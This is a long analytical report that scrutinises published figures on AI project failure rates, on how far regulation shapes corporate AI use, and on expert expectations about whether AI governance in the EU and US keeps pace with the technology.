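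The wording of two other predictions in the same announcement affects how easily they can be tested. Gartner expected a third of business software applications to include AI agents by 2028, up from less than 1% in 2024. Someone could test that by fixing a list of applications now and checking each one in 2028. Gartner also expected agents to make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions by then, up from none in 2024. That is harder to test because nobody keeps a record of such decisions, and people don't agree on whether choosing the wording of an email counts as one.

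### Where the failure rates come from

Articles about failed AI projects often cite four other figures. The 95% figure comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by MIT's NANDA project, which develops technology for networks of AI agents. The 80% figure appears in a 2024 RAND report on why AI projects fail. S&P Global found in 2025 that 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI initiatives, up from 17% a year earlier. Gartner found in a late 2021 survey that 54% of models reached production.

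| Failure rate | Sample | What counted as failure | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NANDA: 95% of organisations | Interviews at 52 organisations, survey answers from 153 leaders, over 300 publicly announced AI projects | No marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit | About six months after the pilot |
| RAND: more than 80% of projects | None for this figure | Not defined for this figure | None stated |
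| S&P Global: 42% of companies | About 1,000 people in North America and Europe | Abandoning most AI initiatives before production | None stated |
| Gartner: 46% of models | 699 people in the United States, Britain and Germany | Not moving from pilot to production | None stated |

The NANDA figure is a share of all organisations, including those that never ran a pilot, although people often quote it as the share of pilots that fail. The report found that 60% of organisations had looked into an AI tool built for a specific task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into successful use. A quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot therefore succeeded, which makes the failure rate 75%. For general chatbots, half of organisations had piloted one and 40% had successfully adopted one, a success rate of 80%.

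The 95% is also imprecise. If it came from the 52 organisations that NANDA interviewed, the successful 5% would be two or three of them. Even if the sample were random, three successes out of 52 would be compatible with a true success rate from about 1% to 16%. NANDA called the figures only "directionally accurate" because they came from interviews, not company accounts.

The short time limit may matter more than either problem. In Deloitte's 2025 survey of executives in Europe and the Middle East, only 6% reported payback in under a year, which is close to NANDA's 5% after about six months. Many of the projects counted in the 95% may have been too new to judge.

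RAND cited the 80% failure rate for AI projects but did not measure it. Its researchers interviewed 65 experienced data scientists and engineers about why AI projects fail, and mentioned in their introduction that "by some estimates" more than 80% do, twice the rate for other IT projects. The interviews can show why projects fail but not how often, because the interviewers asked to hear about failures. Attributing the 80% to RAND therefore gives an estimate of uncertain origin the authority of a research finding.

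S&P Global's survey is larger and its question is clearer, but its 42% is a share of companies, which is easy to mistake for a share of projects. This measure can also exaggerate changes in the failure rate. If every company ran nine proofs of concept, each with an independent 35% chance of being scrapped, about 17% of companies would scrap most of theirs. If that chance rose to 46%, about 40% of companies would. The share of companies would more than double, although the scrapping rate had risen by less than a third. Real companies differ in size and skill, so this example doesn't reproduce the survey, but it shows that the survey's jump from 17% to 42% needn't mean AI projects became two and a half times as likely to fail.

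Gartner's 54% dates from before ChatGPT, when companies mostly used AI to make predictions from their own data. The AI, Data and Analytics Network notes that 72% of respondents said they had the staff they needed, so a talent shortage doesn't easily explain the result. The figure's main weakness is that it has no time limit, so it doesn't separate pilots that failed from those that began a month before the survey and haven't reached production yet.

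The remaining 46% happens to match S&P Global's average for scrapped proofs of concept. This makes it less likely that generative AI caused a sudden rise in failures, and losing close to half of all trials may be normal. But the surveys differ too much to prove that nothing has changed since 2021.

Abandoning projects may also make business sense. Suppose a company spends $50,000 on each of ten proofs of concept, drops nine and earns $2 million from the tenth. Its failure rate is 90%, but it makes a profit of $1.5 million. A company that abandons nothing may be choosing only safe projects or continuing with bad ones.

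*Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data* (Hale, November 2026) reported that over half of firms had abandoned AI projects because of unclear goals. This figure may mean very little if a single abandoned project is enough for a firm to count. A firm with seven projects, each with a 10% chance of being abandoned for this reason, has a 52% chance of abandoning at least one.

### How many independent reports are there?

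Several reports that agree are more convincing than one only if an error in one wouldn't carry over to the others. Stanford HAI, for example, takes its company adoption rate from McKinsey's survey, so any error in the survey's rate would appear in both reports. Stanford HAI describes the survey results as self-reported and "directional rather than comprehensive".

Errors can also arise when a forecast is repeated. Horwath HTL presents Gartner's 30% forecast as the result of a survey of 822 business leaders, but Gartner's announcement used that survey only to illustrate the benefits of AI.

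Even reports that collect their own data can share errors, for example because they all survey people who are interested in AI. A standard formula shows how much this matters. Let *k* be the number of reports, and *r* the average correlation between their errors, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. If each report's error has variance σ², the average of all *k* reports has an error variance of σ² × (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. The average of *n* fully independent reports would have a variance of σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent reports that the *k* reports are worth:

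*n* = *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Ten reports with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, because *n* can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 2 here, and even a hundred reports would be equivalent to slightly less than two. With a correlation of 0.2, ten reports would be equivalent to about 3.6.

Nobody knows the value of *r* for reports on AI projects. Similar results don't establish it, because accurate reports would also agree. The formula also assumes that the reports are equally accurate and estimate the same quantity, but the four failure rates measure different things. It is still useful for showing that moderate shared error can make a long list of agreeing reports little more informative than a single report.

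Commercial interests may lead different firms to make the same errors. Gartner explains why half of generative AI projects fail, then invites readers to talk to the firm about avoiding failure. Deloitte and McKinsey also sell help with the problems their surveys describe. All three benefit if managers believe AI is too important to ignore and too difficult to manage alone, and reports of wide adoption and frequent failure encourage both beliefs.

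Gartner has rules against favouring particular suppliers. Its analysts can't own shares in the companies or sectors they cover, and Gartner says suppliers can't buy influence over its research, although they do buy its services and exhibition space at its conferences. It also keeps studies done for individual clients out of its published research. When a court dismissed a technology provider's lawsuit over Gartner's research, the firm repeated in its *Office of the Ombudsman* that it was not "pay for play". These rules address the risk that one supplier gets better treatment than another, but not the interest that every advisory firm has in demand for advice.

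A commercial interest doesn't prove that a figure is wrong, and Gartner publishes findings that some of its customers won't like, such as its estimate that only about 130 suppliers of AI agents were genuine. Gartner also points out that it neither sells nor installs technology, so it has less to gain than a consultancy when a client goes ahead with a project.

The best defence of commercial research is that these firms can reach people academics usually can't. A company has little reason to tell a university about an expensive failure, but it may tell an adviser who is bound by confidentiality and might help. NANDA interviewed people at 52 organisations, while Gartner has more than 15,000 clients. Academics can sometimes match that reach. Yotzov and colleagues did so with their panels of executives, but they asked about AI use and its effects, not about abandoned projects.

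Access on that scale would let Gartner test its forecasts much better than either has been tested so far. The firm could list the agent projects under way at a fixed group of clients, define cancellation in advance, and, without naming any clients, publish how many projects survive to the end of 2027.

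## How much do organisations say regulation shapes their use of AI?

Most organisations say regulation influences how they manage AI, and many say unclear rules hold them back. Far fewer say the law stops them from using it.

The main evidence on regulation's influence comes from a survey of *responsible AI*, the practices an organisation adopts to make its AI systems safe, fair and reliable. Stanford HAI and McKinsey have run it twice, separately from McKinsey's yearly survey of AI use. The first round had 759 respondents from more than 30 countries, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). About 500 organisations took part in the second, in December 2025 and January 2026, according to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026). Respondents were responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk or investment. There were no responses from China.

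Stanford HAI gives only a chart title, "Percentage of organizations influenced by AI regulations in responsible AI decision-making", and not the exact question. Respondents could choose several items from a list that included both laws and non-binding documents. Stanford HAI labels the two survey rounds 2024 and 2025.

| Item on the list | What it asks for | Binding on companies? | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
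| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | A lawful reason for using personal data, openness about the use, and safeguards | Yes | 65% | 60% |
| EU AI Act | No prohibited uses; risk management, records and human oversight for high-risk systems | Yes, in stages | 41% | 43% |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A documented system for managing AI, with assigned duties, risk assessments and audits | No | Not offered | 36% |
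| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Steps for identifying, measuring and managing the risks of AI | No | Not offered | 33% |
| US presidential executive order on AI | Mainly action by federal agencies | Mostly not | 19% | 21% |
| OECD AI Principles | Support from governments for values such as transparency | No | 21% | 16% |
| None of these, or no change | | | 17% | 12% |

The GDPR has applied since May 2018. It also covers companies outside the EU that sell to people there or monitor their behaviour, and fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. It is a data protection law, not an AI law, but most business AI uses personal data. It restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects, so a bank that lets an algorithm reject loan applications usually has to let applicants request a human review.

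ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. A company can pay an outside auditor to certify that it meets the standard. The NIST framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is free guidance with no certification. Both are voluntary, although a supplier may have little choice if a large customer requires one in a contract.

So "regulatory influence" in this survey includes a good deal that isn't regulation. Still, 60% of organisations chose the GDPR, so at least that many cited a binding law. Since 88% cited something, at most 28% cited only voluntary documents, the executive order or items outside the list.

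### Two readings of the same results

Stanford HAI and McKinsey interpret the change between the rounds differently. Stanford HAI sees a shift towards AI-specific frameworks and technical standards, and points out that fewer organisations now report no regulatory influence. McKinsey points out that some frameworks have lost influence, and suggests companies now adopt responsible AI less for compliance and more because it is good for business.

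Neither reading has much support. The share of organisations reporting no influence fell from 17% to 12%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the 2025 survey added two options, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001. A company that followed only the NIST framework had to choose "none" or "other" in 2024, but could choose NIST in 2025. If just one in seven of the organisations that chose ISO/IEC 42001 had no other influence, they would account for the whole five-point fall.

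The shift towards AI-specific rules also comes largely from the new answer options. The AI Act gained two points, but even if both rounds had been random samples, chance could easily produce a difference of up to about five and a half points. The GDPR's fall is right at the edge of that margin. The OECD principles lost five points, slightly more than chance would usually produce. But they are the vaguest item on the list, and respondents who had ticked them for lack of a better option may have moved to ISO or NIST.

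The 21% for the US executive order is the hardest figure to interpret. In the first round, the option referred to President Biden's order of October 2023. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, almost a year before the second round. Some respondents may still have been using procedures they had set up under Biden's order. Others may have had one of Trump's orders in mind, which generally aim to reduce regulation. The 21% could therefore include both organisations that kept safeguards and organisations that dropped them.

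The survey also doesn't measure how strong the influence was. A company that made a small change to its privacy notice counts the same as one that cancelled a product. And the chart covers only decisions on responsible AI, so it doesn't establish the broader claim that regulation shapes what gets built.

### Unclear rules as an obstacle

A rule can influence a company without obstructing it. A hospital required to test a diagnostic system before using it may end up with a better system, and may have planned the tests anyway. To find out whether regulation obstructs companies, researchers have to ask about obstacles.

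The second round did, in two separate questions.

| Obstacle | To responsible AI measures | To fully scaling AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in knowledge and training | 59% | Not reported |
| Security and risk concerns | Not reported | 62% |
| Lack of resources or budget | 48% | 34% |
| Regulatory uncertainty | 41% | 38% |
| Technical limitations | 38% | 38% |

The 41% is the share of respondents who said that uncertainty about the rules made it harder to put safeguards in place, not the share of companies that regulation keeps from using AI. A company that doesn't know what records a regulator will require may, for example, put off building the system to keep them. The figure barely changed from 40% in the first round, while the share citing gaps in knowledge rose from 51% to 59%.

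The 38% for AI agents comes closer to measuring obstruction, but it too concerns regulatory uncertainty rather than strict rules. A government could reduce that uncertainty by repealing a rule, publishing clear guidance on it, or passing a strict law and leaving it unchanged for ten years. Deregulation is therefore only one of several ways to address the concern behind the 38%. Security and risk concerns were far more common, at 62%, and changing the law would not remove most of them.

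In the second round, 16% of respondents said their own responsible AI policies had slowed product launches, and 19% said the policies had sped them up. These shares had risen by four and five percentage points respectively since the first round. Companies can drop the parts of an internal policy that cost too much, but they can't do that with a law, so these figures are weak evidence about the burden of the GDPR or the AI Act. They do suggest that additional procedures don't always delay products.

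### What companies do about compliance

In the same survey, 63% of organisations considered regulatory compliance a relevant AI risk, and 53% said they were actively working to reduce it, up from 50% a year earlier. If the 53% were all among the 63%, about one in six organisations that considered the risk relevant were not actively working to reduce it.

For inaccurate output, the figures were 74% and 71%, so almost everyone who saw that risk was acting on it. This may be because wrong answers annoy customers the same day, whereas a breach of the law may have no consequences for the organisation until a regulator or court takes notice.

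"Working to reduce" a risk can also mean different things. Stanford HAI describes the first-round answers as active mitigation, while McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* describes them as investment in reducing the risk. A company could invest by hiring a consultant without changing any of its AI systems.

Companies have made some changes that are easier to verify. Between the two rounds, the share with no responsible AI policy fell from 24% to 11%, and the share that put their risk and compliance department in charge of AI governance rose from 13% to 19%. Changes to policies and responsibilities are among the first a company would make, whether or not it went on to change its products.

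In Deloitte's survey of August and September 2025, half of respondents also named legal, intellectual property or regulatory compliance as one of the AI risks that worried their organisation most, behind data privacy and security at 73%. This broad category includes companies that fear a copyright lawsuit but have no complaint about regulators. One AI leader Deloitte interviewed had discovered that the company had no clear list of the AI tools and models it was running. Such a company may sincerely report that the AI Act influences it, but it can't apply the Act's rules for high-risk systems without knowing which systems it has.

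Deloitte also reports that 77% of companies consider an AI product's country of origin when they choose a supplier, and that 58% build their AI systems mainly with local suppliers. Regulation is one reason, because some countries restrict where companies may store or process data. A former vice president of a telecommunications company described customers who insisted on infrastructure in their own country. For some of them, the company was building a small language model there to comply with import and export rules. Without those rules, these customers could have used a larger model hosted elsewhere.

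It is less clear how much of the 77% or the 58% comes from regulation. A company may prefer a local supplier because it distrusts a foreign government or wants support in its own language. American companies may buy American products because many of the leading ones are American. These companies made up 1,200 of Deloitte's 3,235 respondents. If 90% of them bought mainly from American suppliers, the overall figure would reach 58% even if only about 39% of companies elsewhere bought locally.

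The regional figures are also evidence against regulation being the main explanation. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 32% of companies relied on foreign products for most of their AI, compared with 11% in the Americas. If strict rules were enough to make companies buy locally, the region that includes the EU should have had the lower figure. European companies may want local suppliers but be unable to find enough of them.

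### Companies that stayed away from AI

Every company in Deloitte's survey already used AI daily, and respondents to the responsible AI survey managed AI, its risks or spending on it. So neither survey provides much evidence about companies that considered AI but gave up because of the law.

Surveying only companies that use AI can hide a large effect of regulation. Suppose 1,000 companies want to use AI and regulation keeps 200 of them from doing so. Of the 800 that go ahead, 80 call regulation a serious obstacle. A survey of AI users would report 10%, although regulation had stopped or seriously hindered 280 of the original 1,000, or 28%. Stricter rules can make the problem worse, because the companies with the strongest complaints are the most likely to be missing from the sample.

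Official surveys include organisations that don't use AI, but two of them give very different answers. Statistics Canada (2025) found that in the third quarter of 2025, two thirds of Canadian businesses had no plans to use AI over the next 12 months. Only 2.2% of that group said laws and regulations prevented or restricted its use, up from 1.4% a year earlier. The 2.2% amounts to about 1.5% of all Canadian businesses. The most common reason, given by 78.1% of the group, was that AI wasn't relevant to what the business sold.

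In Eurostat's 2025 survey of EU businesses with at least ten workers, 53.6% of those not using AI gave unclear legal consequences as a reason, according to *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, a page from the Bulgarian chamber of commerce (BCCI). 52.7% cited concerns about data protection and privacy, and 70.3% cited a lack of expertise.

Much of the difference comes from who answered. Eurostat's percentages cover only businesses that had considered using AI at some point, which leaves out most of those with no interest in it. Removing the 78.1% of the Canadian group that called AI irrelevant gives a rough adjustment. The remaining 21.9% would then include all respondents who gave another reason, unless some of them also called AI irrelevant.

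| Reason for not using AI | Canada, as published | Canada, without those who called AI irrelevant | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy (Canada: or security; EU: data protection) | 8.1% | At most 37% | 52.7% |
| Law | 2.2% | At most 10% | 53.6% |

The adjustment brings the privacy figures fairly close together but leaves the legal ones far apart, probably in part because the surveys worded the legal option differently. Statistics Canada offered "laws and regulations prevent or restrict use of AI", while Eurostat's option was a lack of clarity about the legal consequences. A manager who has never read the AI Act could truthfully choose Eurostat's option, but would need to know of an actual restriction to choose the Canadian one. The laws also differ, since the EU has a general AI law and Canada does not.

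The EU figure also looks larger than it is, because it covers only businesses that considered AI and decided against it. If these were a tenth of all EU businesses, those that cited legal uncertainty would make up about 5% of all businesses. Companies could give several reasons, so some of that 5% would have stayed away anyway because they lacked staff who understood the technology.

Differences between member states suggest that EU law isn't the main obstacle to AI adoption. The GDPR and the AI Act apply in every member state, but Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026) puts the share of businesses using AI at 42% in Denmark and 16.4% in Italy. Any differences in how national regulators enforce these laws are unlikely to explain a gap this large. The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up* argues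 that regulation contributes less to Europe's lag behind the United States than lobbyists claim, and puts more weight on scarce capital and skills. That fits Eurostat's ranking of obstacles, in which lack of expertise is well ahead of the law. Lighter rules might still increase AI use across the EU, because a comparison between member states wouldn't reveal an effect that slowed them all equally.

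### Reasons to exaggerate

Companies may also overstate the burden of rules that politicians are still negotiating, because they lose nothing by complaining and a high figure may help to weaken the final text. When Euronews (2026) reported Eurostat's results in May, EU policymakers were trying to simplify the rules on both AI and data protection, so anyone who wanted the rules simplified further could cite the results.

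The incentive to exaggerate is probably weak in a large official survey, where no single answer makes a difference and most respondents run small businesses with no lobbying strategy. It is much stronger when a trade association surveys its members for a campaign. But an exaggerated answer can also be sincere. Until a law is final, a manager has to guess what it will require and may assume the strictest version. Once the law is final, the company may find that it doesn't cover its products, or that a supplier has already done most of the compliance work.

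The responsible AI survey may overstate the influence of regulation and standards for different reasons. Many of its respondents manage AI governance for a living, and their jobs are more important if regulation matters. Saying that a recognised standard guides the company's decisions also sounds better than saying that nothing does.

Asking the same companies about a rule before and after it takes effect would show how much they had exaggerated. Researchers could also rely less on what companies say about regulation and look at what changes when they encounter it.

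### What changes when companies face new rules

In an experiment for *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (2019), Lee, Larsen and colleagues randomly divided more than a thousand American managers into groups. Some groups read about a form of AI regulation, and a control group did not. All the managers then answered the same questions about their plans for AI.

Managers who had read about a general AI law intended to use AI in about 16% fewer business processes than the control group. Information about regulation also made managers attach more importance to issues such as safety and privacy. They planned to spend more on developing an AI strategy, and less on training staff and buying AI software. A survey that asked only about regulation's influence, or only about the obstacles it creates, would have captured only part of this response.

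The managers in the experiment reported only their intentions, minutes after reading about a law. Such plans are not a reliable guide to what companies will do: McKinsey's respondents expected AI to shrink their workforces more than twice as often as it did. The eventual effect of a law could be smaller than in the experiment, because real companies have months to learn what it requires and adapt. It could also be larger, because the managers faced no fines.

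Studies of the GDPR can measure companies' actual behaviour. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses seven years of a large cloud-computing provider's records of its customers' data storage and computing. It compares how both changed after the GDPR at EU companies and at similar American ones. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, removes trends that affected both groups, such as falling storage prices.

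EU companies reduced their data storage by 26% and their data processing by 15% relative to the American companies. They may still have stored more data than before, because these figures compare the change in the EU with the change in America. If American companies had increased their storage by 50%, for example, an 11% increase in the EU would count as a 26% reduction, because 1.11 is 26% less than 1.5. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the law had the same effect on companies as a 20% rise in the cost of data.

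Some EU customers may have moved data to their own servers or to another provider, which would make the effect look too large. But some of the American companies had European customers and had to comply with the GDPR too, which would hide part of the effect. One aim of the GDPR is to stop companies from keeping personal data they don't need, so the reduction isn't purely harmful. It could matter a great deal for AI, because companies train and adapt many systems on their own data.

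The cloud study follows companies that stayed in business. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, also covers products that disappeared or never existed. It uses data on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps left the store because of the GDPR, and the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. Janssen and colleagues estimate that the law reduced the benefit consumers got from apps by about a third in the long run, without counting any gain in privacy. The estimate comes from a model of how apps enter the market and how people choose between them. A survey of app companies in 2019 would have missed the developers who had left and those who had never started.

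The app study has no comparison group like the American companies, because the store sold the same apps in Europe and elsewhere. It therefore depends more on timing, and anything else that changed in the app store around May 2018 could distort the result. The apps that left may also have had few users, in which case losing a third of the apps would matter less than it sounds.

Neither GDPR result necessarily applies to the AI Act. The GDPR affected almost every business with customer records at once, whereas the AI Act's heaviest duties cover a limited set of high-risk uses and take effect in stages. The Act may barely affect a company that uses AI only to draft emails, but a company that sells software for screening job applicants may have to redesign its product.

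## Do experts expect regulation to steer AI or to fall behind it?

Most of the experts surveyed expect governments to struggle to keep up with AI, and more of them worry about too little regulation than too much. The evidence for the first finding is weaker, because it comes mainly from 22 people in one European study. Events up to December 2026 have been mixed. The European Union has postponed many of its AI rules, while American authorities have begun to intervene, partly under laws much older than AI.

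### The European Delphi study

For *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) invited 203 experts from universities, think tanks, companies and EU institutions to answer two rounds of questions about the future of AI governance in Europe. Between April and June 2024, 29 of them took part, only three of whom worked in industry. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second, including 12 who answered both.

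The study was a *Policy Delphi*, a variant of the Delphi method designed to bring out the range of opinion rather than narrow it. Ojanen and colleagues wrote new questions for the second round and let new people join, so panellists never revised their first answers in light of the group's. This kept the results free of the pull towards the majority that can build up in an ordinary Delphi study, but it also meant that nobody had to reconsider an answer after reading another panellist's reasons.

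In the first round, panellists rated how likely and how desirable each statement was on five-point scales. The table combines the two points above neutral and the two points below it. The shares come from converting the published percentages and averages back into numbers of people.

| Statement | Likely | Neutral | Unlikely | Desirable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over ten years, AI will develop too fast for governments to keep up | 82% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
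| In the next few years, safety concerns will lead to severe restrictions on larger models | 14% | 41% | 45% | 48% |
| Robust global governance of AI will exist by the end of the decade | 27% | 36% | 36% | 86% |
| EU rules will hinder innovation and drive companies, investors and workers away | 18% | 36% | 45% | 5% |

Of the 22 panellists, 18 rated the first statement "likely" or "very likely". Ojanen and colleagues report this share as 81% because they added two rounded figures, but 18/22 is closer to 82%. Of the 21 who rated the outcome's desirability, 86% called it undesirable and none called it desirable.

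If the 22 had been a random sample of European AI policy experts, the *Wilson interval*, a margin of error suited to small samples, would show how uncertain the figure is:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the share who agreed, *n* is the number of respondents, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 18/22 and *n* = 22, the interval runs from 61% to 93%. A majority of such experts would probably agree, but that majority could be modest or nearly unanimous. The sample wasn't random, though, and 181 of the 203 people invited didn't answer the first round. If only half of those 181 would have agreed, the share among all 203 would be 53%.

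The statement is also easy to accept because it predicts only that fast development will result in "regulatory gaps", and some gap is almost certain to appear in any decade. Panellists seem to have considered the problem less serious than the 82% suggests. When they chose up to three important gaps in the EU's approach from a list of ten, only five picked the pace of technology, while twelve picked the concentration of power in large American companies and the risk that industry would capture its regulators, which was also among the top concerns in the Council on Foreign Relations' survey.

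The study's consensus labels can overstate agreement. Ojanen and colleagues call consensus "high" when two neighbouring answers together exceed 80%, "medium" above 70% and "low" above 60%, and one of the two answers can be "neutral". The statement about severe restrictions for larger models counts as high consensus because nine panellists answered "neutral" and nine "unlikely", which again makes 18 of 22. Only ten thought such restrictions unlikely or very unlikely, whereas the 18 who expected AI to outpace governments included no neutral answers. If neutral answers are excluded, the statement about pace still has high consensus, but the one about restrictions falls below the "low" threshold.

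The same goes for the claim that EU rules will drive innovation away. The study reports low consensus at "neutral to unlikely", with 68% of the panel in that range, but fewer than half considered it unlikely. Few panellists expected an exodus, but they did not agree that there wouldn't be one. In a group this small, a single answer can also change the consensus label. If one of the 18 panellists who expected AI to outpace governments had been neutral instead, the share would have dropped to 77% and the consensus from high to medium.

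### What experts want from regulation

As the table shows, 86% of the panellists wanted robust global governance by the end of the decade, but only 27% thought it likely. Ojanen and colleagues call this the "desirability-probability gap".

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a much larger American survey. Between August and October 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts living in the United States, drawn from authors and speakers at 21 conferences. Of these experts, 56% worried more that the US government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. Another 21% were unsure, so at most 23% leaned the other way. About six in ten members of the public shared the majority's worry. Such agreement between the two groups is unusual. For example, 56% of the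 experts but only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years.

Yet 53% of the experts had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, according to the survey's chapter on regulation, *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). Since 56% feared too little regulation, and the two shares add up to 109%, between 9% and 53% of the experts must have held both views. Someone who held both might still want more rules, in the hope that imperfect ones are better than none.

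Among the experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The two groups had similar views of the government's ability to regulate AI. If Europeans resemble Americans in this, the shortage of industry respondents in the Delphi study could easily have inflated the share of respondents (80%) who rejected continued reliance on industry self-regulation, but it is less likely to explain the panel's doubts about governments.

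Pew's figures represent only the experts who replied, all of them before the 2024 presidential election. Another survey from summer 2024 has far more respondents but provides less information about how much regulation they want. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 4,260 researchers, about 4% of those invited. Almost all of them agreed that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups of people. Asked for their biggest worry about AI, 4% gave an answer about regulation. These answers include worries about too little regulation, too much regulation and bad rules, so they don't show whether researchers lean towards more regulation or less.

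Experts who agree that governments should act may still disagree about when. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports the views of about 264 AI researchers on what governments should do about AI systems capable of having experiences, such as feelings. Some 78% rejected the idea that governments should never regulate such systems, but no timetable had majority support, with 41% wanting regulation now and 38% wanting it once such systems existed or were about to. These results concern a kind of AI that may never exist, so they don't carry over to rules on hiring software.

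No institution exists to turn such opinions into a considered joint position. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) argues that NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, should take on that role, following the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The European panel gave a similar idea, "a new scientific body" along the lines of the IPCC or the physics laboratory CERN, a median importance of 4 out of 5, but opinions were split, with an interquartile range of 3. Some of that spread may come from the question, which grouped two different kinds of body, since the IPCC reviews research and CERN carries it out.

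### Can law keep pace with AI?

People who think law always lags behind technology often cite the *Collingridge dilemma*. A new technology is easy to control before anyone knows what harm it will do, but by the time the harm is clear, the technology is too entrenched to change easily. The AI Act fits this account fairly well. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT, and its original focus on high-risk uses didn't suit models that people can use for almost anything, so lawmakers added separate rules for those models during the negotiations. The law took years to draft, yet one of the European panellists said that many people still thought it rushed. In the LEAP survey of May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that both optimists and pessimists expected faster AI progress to leave less time for policy to adapt.

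But a law can still be useful if it arrives late, just as a speed limit introduced after the first cars still affects how people drive. One European panellist argued that regulation sets out a society's values, and that new technologies have to align with these, "not the other way around".

That panellist also pointed out that some laws are *technology-neutral*, meaning that they regulate what people do without naming the tools. Such laws can apply to inventions that lawmakers did not foresee. The best evidence for this comes from the GDPR, a data protection law that the EU adopted in 2016, before modern language models existed. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research organisation GovAI, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK,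 relative to the United States. The paper tentatively identifies regulation as the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases, and data protection law as the main regulatory barrier.

A neutral law can still fall behind because someone has to work out what it means for each new technology. The delays may have happened partly because regulators were slow to explain how data protection rules applied to training a model on personal data. The United States could face a similar problem if Congress overrides state AI laws but spares "generally applicable" ones. LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* found little case law on what that phrase would mean for AI, and predicts that courts will disagree about it.

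The European panel put more weight on enforcement. In the second round, 15 of 18 people said that sufficient resources for the authorities were important for keeping EU regulation up to date, and 12 chose "very important". Only 11 said the same of a technology-neutral definition of AI, and nine of supervised trial schemes known as *regulatory sandboxes*. A law with a neutral definition of AI still applies only to AI, so this result doesn't quite show opposition to neutral laws. Panellists also didn't have to choose between the options, and some worked for EU institutions that might receive the extra resources.

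A comparison between the EU and the UK better supports their view. The two have broadly similar data protection laws, yet the EU had about 15 more delayed or withheld releases. GovAI thinks the likely reasons are that the EU enforces its rules more strictly and clarifies them more slowly. Non-regulatory causes can't explain the whole difference. A company may launch in English first, for example, but GovAI attributes only nine of the 68 cases to causes such as language support and limited computing power, which is too few even if all nine were in the EU.

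Ojanen and colleagues draw on research into EU telecommunications law to argue that lasting political commitment matters more than clever drafting. But that commitment includes leaving the law's text and deadlines in place, because an authority can't enforce a duty that doesn't yet apply.

Another view is that regulation mainly moves activity elsewhere. The strongest evidence for this is Meta's record. The company delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK. The study of Google's app store also found that the GDPR caused many apps to disappear. But about nine in ten of the model releases reached the EU on time, and GovAI found no delays to publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. Europeans had to wait 71 days to use the highest-ranked model, Claude 3 Opus, through its web app, but developers could build on it from the start.

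A late product launch is also different from the departure of companies, investors and workers that the European panel considered. GovAI's data can't show whether a start-up moved to California or never opened in Berlin. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused delays, but its data are a limited test of the Act. The Act's rules for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the data, and authorities couldn't enforce them until August 2026.

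Some rules may attract investment. Companies in a regulatory sandbox develop and test AI under supervision, and avoid administrative fines if they follow the authority's guidance in good faith. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*, supporters cite a study in which participants raised significantly more capital than comparable companies. However, the participants may have been more promising before they joined, and investors may value a regulator's attention less once many companies have it.

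### What happened next

The EU delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems before most of them took effect. The European Parliament approved the changes, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in June 2026, and the Council gave final approval on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Rules for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants, now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, according to Mills' *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026). Companies will have had 40 months to prepare since the Act entered into force, instead of 24. Other high-risk rules now apply from August 2028.

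The postponement fits the panel's expectation that governments would fall behind, but it happened because politicians chose to delay the rules in the name of simplification and competitiveness, not because AI advanced too fast for them. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* discusses another problem, that the technical standards meant to help companies comply were also late. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the EU only gained time, because the demands on high-risk systems, which she considers excessive, remain. Members of Germany's Social Democratic Party had objected for the opposite reason, warning that weakening the Act would leave gaps in protection and help foreign companies more than European ones, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*.

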